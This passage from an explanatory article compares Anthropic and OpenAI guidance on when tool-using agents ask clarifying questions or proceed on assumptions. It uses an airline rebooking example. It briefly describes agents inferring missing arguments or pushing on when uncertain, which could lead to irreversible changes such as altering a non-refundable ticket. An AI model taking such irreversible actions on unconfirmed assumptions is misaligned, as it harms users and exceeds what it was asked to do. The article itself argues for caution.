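Anthropic's advice is mainly about which model to choose. Its *define tools* page recommends Claude Opus 4.8 for complex tools and ambiguous requests because that model asks for clarification when needed, and warns that the smaller Haiku models may infer missing arguments. An older Anthropic page says that Sonnet is more likely to ask if prompted to think before calling a tool, but that no model is guaranteed to ask, especially when the request is ambiguous.

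Anthropic also tells developers how to make Claude call tools more readily, even by telling it to always call a tool before responding. An agent that follows this instruction cannot ask the user anything first, so the instruction may be a poor choice where a call changes a record. It would be less risky if the only tools available then were lookups.

OpenAI puts more weight on finishing the task. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers a sample prompt for developers who want fewer clarifying questions. The prompt tells the agent never to stop when uncertain, but to "research or deduce the most reasonable approach and continue". OpenAI's more recent *prompt guidance*, which covers GPT-6.2, recommends a more cautious approach, in which the agent makes "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and states them to the user.

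A wrong assumption does less harm if the user can reverse its effects, and stating the assumption lets the user know that the agent has made one. An agent could reasonably assume that "3/12" means 3 December while it searches for flights, as long as it says so. The agent should ask before it changes a non-refundable ticket on the same assumption, because that change would not be reversible.

The same guidance says developers can give the agent a tool that sends the user a question while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. John Smith's agent could ask which date he means and look up his booking while it waits, so the question would take less of his time. For coding agents, OpenAI's *gpt 5.5* advises developers to state when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help. An airline could similarly let its agent search on an assumed value but require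 a confirmed booking before any change.
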